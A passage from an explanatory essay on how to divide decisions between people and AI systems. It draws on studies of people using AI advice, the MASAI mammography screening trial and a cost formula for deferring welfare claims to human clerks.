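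In this model, someone with a β of 1 loses at most about 1.5 percentage points by counting shared evidence twice. The greater danger may be that she becomes too confident and doesn't ask for another document.

Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. The AI's help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%.

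| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |

People with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. With the weaker Llama model, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The shortfall with GPT-4o arose mainly because people trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. Correlation neglect, or ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and one's own, doesn't explain it. Kong and colleagues estimated that only 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what people already had. The data ruled out complete neglect of this overlap, but couldn't show how well people allowed for it. At that 28% weight, even a person who ignored the overlap completely could do worse than they did alone only if it exceeded 86%.

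Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule for disagreements that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question. For GPT-4o, the rule picked the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. For Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real people, probably because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

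These were online workers answering exam questions with models from 2024. Overlap may be much higher at the welfare office, where the clerk and the program read the same file. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent judgements from people and an AI more reliably outperforms either alone. The clerk and the program could each record an estimate of the claimant's income, and a formula could average the two.

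### Advising on every scan or sorting the scans

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues had radiologists assess X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and compared their estimates with those of an expert panel. Hundreds of radiologists took part, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) attributes this partly to people discounting the AI when it was right. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen in the X-ray. Amin and colleagues add that the predictions made diagnosis worse in some circumstances.

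An interview published by MIT IDE suggests training people to reason better about probabilities and designing AI with this bias in mind. A third option is to have the AI determine how much human attention each scan gets, so that results depend less on how well radiologists combine its predictions with their own.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of dividing breast cancer screening between radiologists and an AI program. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the low-scoring mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,900 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022, and followed them for two years. The counts come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported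 mammography more effective than standard screening*.

| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| False positives | 1.4% | 1.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screening that seemed clear. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that dense breast tissue may have hidden the cancer at screening, or the cancer may have grown quickly since. These cancers are typically aggressive, so the number of them is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds.

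The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, which some news reports attributed to AI. But HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio between the groups, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, but it did not show that it was better. According to an earlier report from the trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Getting results that are about as good or better with so much less work is a strong reason to use AI, even if it prevents no interval cancers.

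The share of cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this is harder to interpret. Screening found about 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group, or 76 more in total, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers may be ones the next screening would have found anyway. Some may never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises the share caught without helping anyone.

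The two studies don't prove that sorting scans works better than advising on them. They used different scans, AI systems and measures of success, and MASAI's radiologists got advice as well. MASAI also had no AI-only group, so it can't show complementarity in the strict sense. But it compared two arrangements a hospital might actually use, which is more relevant to the hospital's choice.

The result may not carry over to other countries. The head of an Indian radiology company told PTI that India has more varied equipment and no national screening programme, and that an AI would need testing there first (Telegraph India). England has begun its own three-year trial with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

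### When should the machine pass a case on?

MASAI's program passed every scan to at least one person. Under deferral, the machine decides some cases entirely by itself. It should keep a case when

eₘ × L < eₚ × L + t

where eₘ is the machine's chance of getting this case wrong, eₚ is the person's chance, L is the cost of a mistake, and t is the cost of the person's time.

Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs £400, and the clerk gets 5% of claims wrong and spends ten minutes on each, which costs £4. A claim sent to her has an expected cost of 0.05 × £400 + £4 = £24. The program should decide a claim itself if its chance of error is below 6%, because the expected cost is then less than £24.

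The program in the earlier example is right on 98% of 800 claims and on 58% of another 200, and it reports its confidence accurately. Its mistakes cost an expected £8 per claim on the 800 and £168 per claim on the 200, so it handles the 800 itself and passes the 200 to a person.

| | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Clerk's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program decides everything | 100 | £40,000 | £0 | £40,000 |
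| Clerk decides everything | 50 | £20,000 | £4,000 | £24,000 |
| Deferral, if she is equally good at all claims | 26 | £10,400 | £800 | £11,200 |
| Deferral, if she finds the same claims hard | 56 | £22,400 | £800 | £23,200 |

In the third row, the office achieves complementarity without the clerk having to judge whether a recommendation is right. In the last row, she would still get 5% of all claims wrong on her own, but her error rate is 20% on the 200 and 1.25% on the 800. The rule sends her the same claims as before, because she is still much better at them than the program. But the office now makes six more mistakes than she would have made alone, and saves only £800. An office should therefore measure how well its clerks do on the claims the program would pass on, instead of assuming that their average error rate applies to those claims.

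Deferral helps keep the clerk vigilant, since the program would be wrong on 42% of the claims she sees. It also avoids anchoring if the program passes her the claim without its recommendation. But she never sees the mistakes the program makes with high confidence. If it gave wrong figures with high confidence for people with irregular earnings, none of their claims would reach her. The office would need to give her a random sample of the claims the program kept, which would also help her stay in practice on ordinary claims.

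The £400 in the formula should include what a mistake costs the claimant, which doesn't appear in the office's accounts. An office that counted only its own costs would leave too many claims to the program.

People can also decide in advance when a machine may act alone. In another part of Gor and colleagues' quiz, AI agents could answer without consulting their teammates, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The people could silence an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing this, and they captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions came later than ideal, often after the agent had lost the team points. The welfare office could avoid some of this delay by testing its program on old claims before letting it decide new ones.

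### Which tasks should go to the machine?

Deferral divides the cases within one task between person and machine. An office also has to decide which tasks to give a machine, and it often has no reliable error rates to put in the formula. The table lists six questions it can ask instead.

| Question | Favours the machine | Favours a person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone learn whether past decisions were right? | Yes, soon and for most cases | Rarely or late | Evidence for the machine's side, argument for the person's |
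| Is the environment stable? | New cases resemble old ones | Rules or conditions keep changing | Argument, supported by case studies |
| Do facts outside the record matter? | Seldom | Often, and a person can find them | Mixed evidence |
| What does it cost to check the machine's answer? | Little, so a person can catch its mistakes | So much that nobody will check | Evidence from experiments |
| Can anyone reverse a mistake? | Yes, before it does much harm | No | Argument |
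| Does someone deserve a reason? | No, or a standard reason is enough | Yes, from somebody who can change the result | Argument |

Feedback is the best-supported basis for dividing the work, because formulas built from known outcomes have equalled or beaten experts in most comparisons. Without feedback, both the clerk's experience and the program's record are hard to trust, and the argument for choosing the clerk is that the program might repeat one undetected mistake in every case.

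The evidence on outside facts is mixed. Some people, such as the neonatal nurses, used them well, but the hiring managers seem to have made too many exceptions. The question should therefore be whether people in the job at hand have shown that they use such facts well. Experiments found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer quicker to check, but the experiments didn't test how to divide whole jobs.

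Reversibility affects how much harm a mistake does, but not whether the person or the machine will make fewer mistakes. If the machine is clearly more accurate, the fact that a decision can't be reversed may be a reason to use it. The duty to give a reason for a decision is a moral and legal matter that can't be settled by comparing accuracy.

Some direct evidence also supports dividing up work. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had only four results from divided work, with an average of +0.22 against the better of the person or the AI alone and a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Nobody appears to have tested the six questions together, so an office should use them to decide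 what to try first and then measure the results.

The next table applies them to three tasks.

| | Matching invoices | Reading screening scans | Deciding a disputed benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Fast for underpayments, poor for overpayments | Good, but takes about two years | Poor unless people appeal |
| Stability | High | Fairly high until equipment changes | Low, as rules and lives change |
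| Outside facts | Few | Some, such as a new lump | Many |
| Cost of checking | Low | High, since it takes another reader or more tests | Low for a payslip, high for a disputed story |
| Reversibility | Usually high | Low for a missed cancer | Low if the family loses its home |
| Reason owed | Rarely | Yes, if doctors call someone back | Yes |
| Who does what | Machine pays exact matches, a person handles the rest | Machine sorts, people read | Machine prepares the file, a person decides |

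A program can compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note, and pay it when all three agree. When they don't, or when the supplier's bank details have changed, the program should pass the invoice to a person, because money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. A person should also check a random sample of payments, because suppliers complain about underpayments but may not report overpayments.

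The choice is less clear for screening scans. AI reads mammograms accurately and hospitals can follow patients up, which both favour the machine. However, a missed cancer is so harmful that a hospital needs strong evidence before it removes the last human reader. MASAI supports going from two readers to one for most women, but it didn't test that further step. If a later trial finds that AI alone misses no more cancers, keeping a reader for every scan would be hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, and radiologists could spend that time on women called back after screening.

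A disputed benefit claim should go to a person, because the claimant is saying that the record is wrong or that the rule shouldn't apply, and the program has only the record and the rule. The program can still fetch the payslips, calculate the claimant's income and show the clerk how the office decided similar cases, which would make clerks more consistent with one another. On any part of the dispute that depends on judgement, the clerk should write down her own view before she sees a recommendation. If the dispute is about a sum, the program can add it up and she can check the payslips it used.
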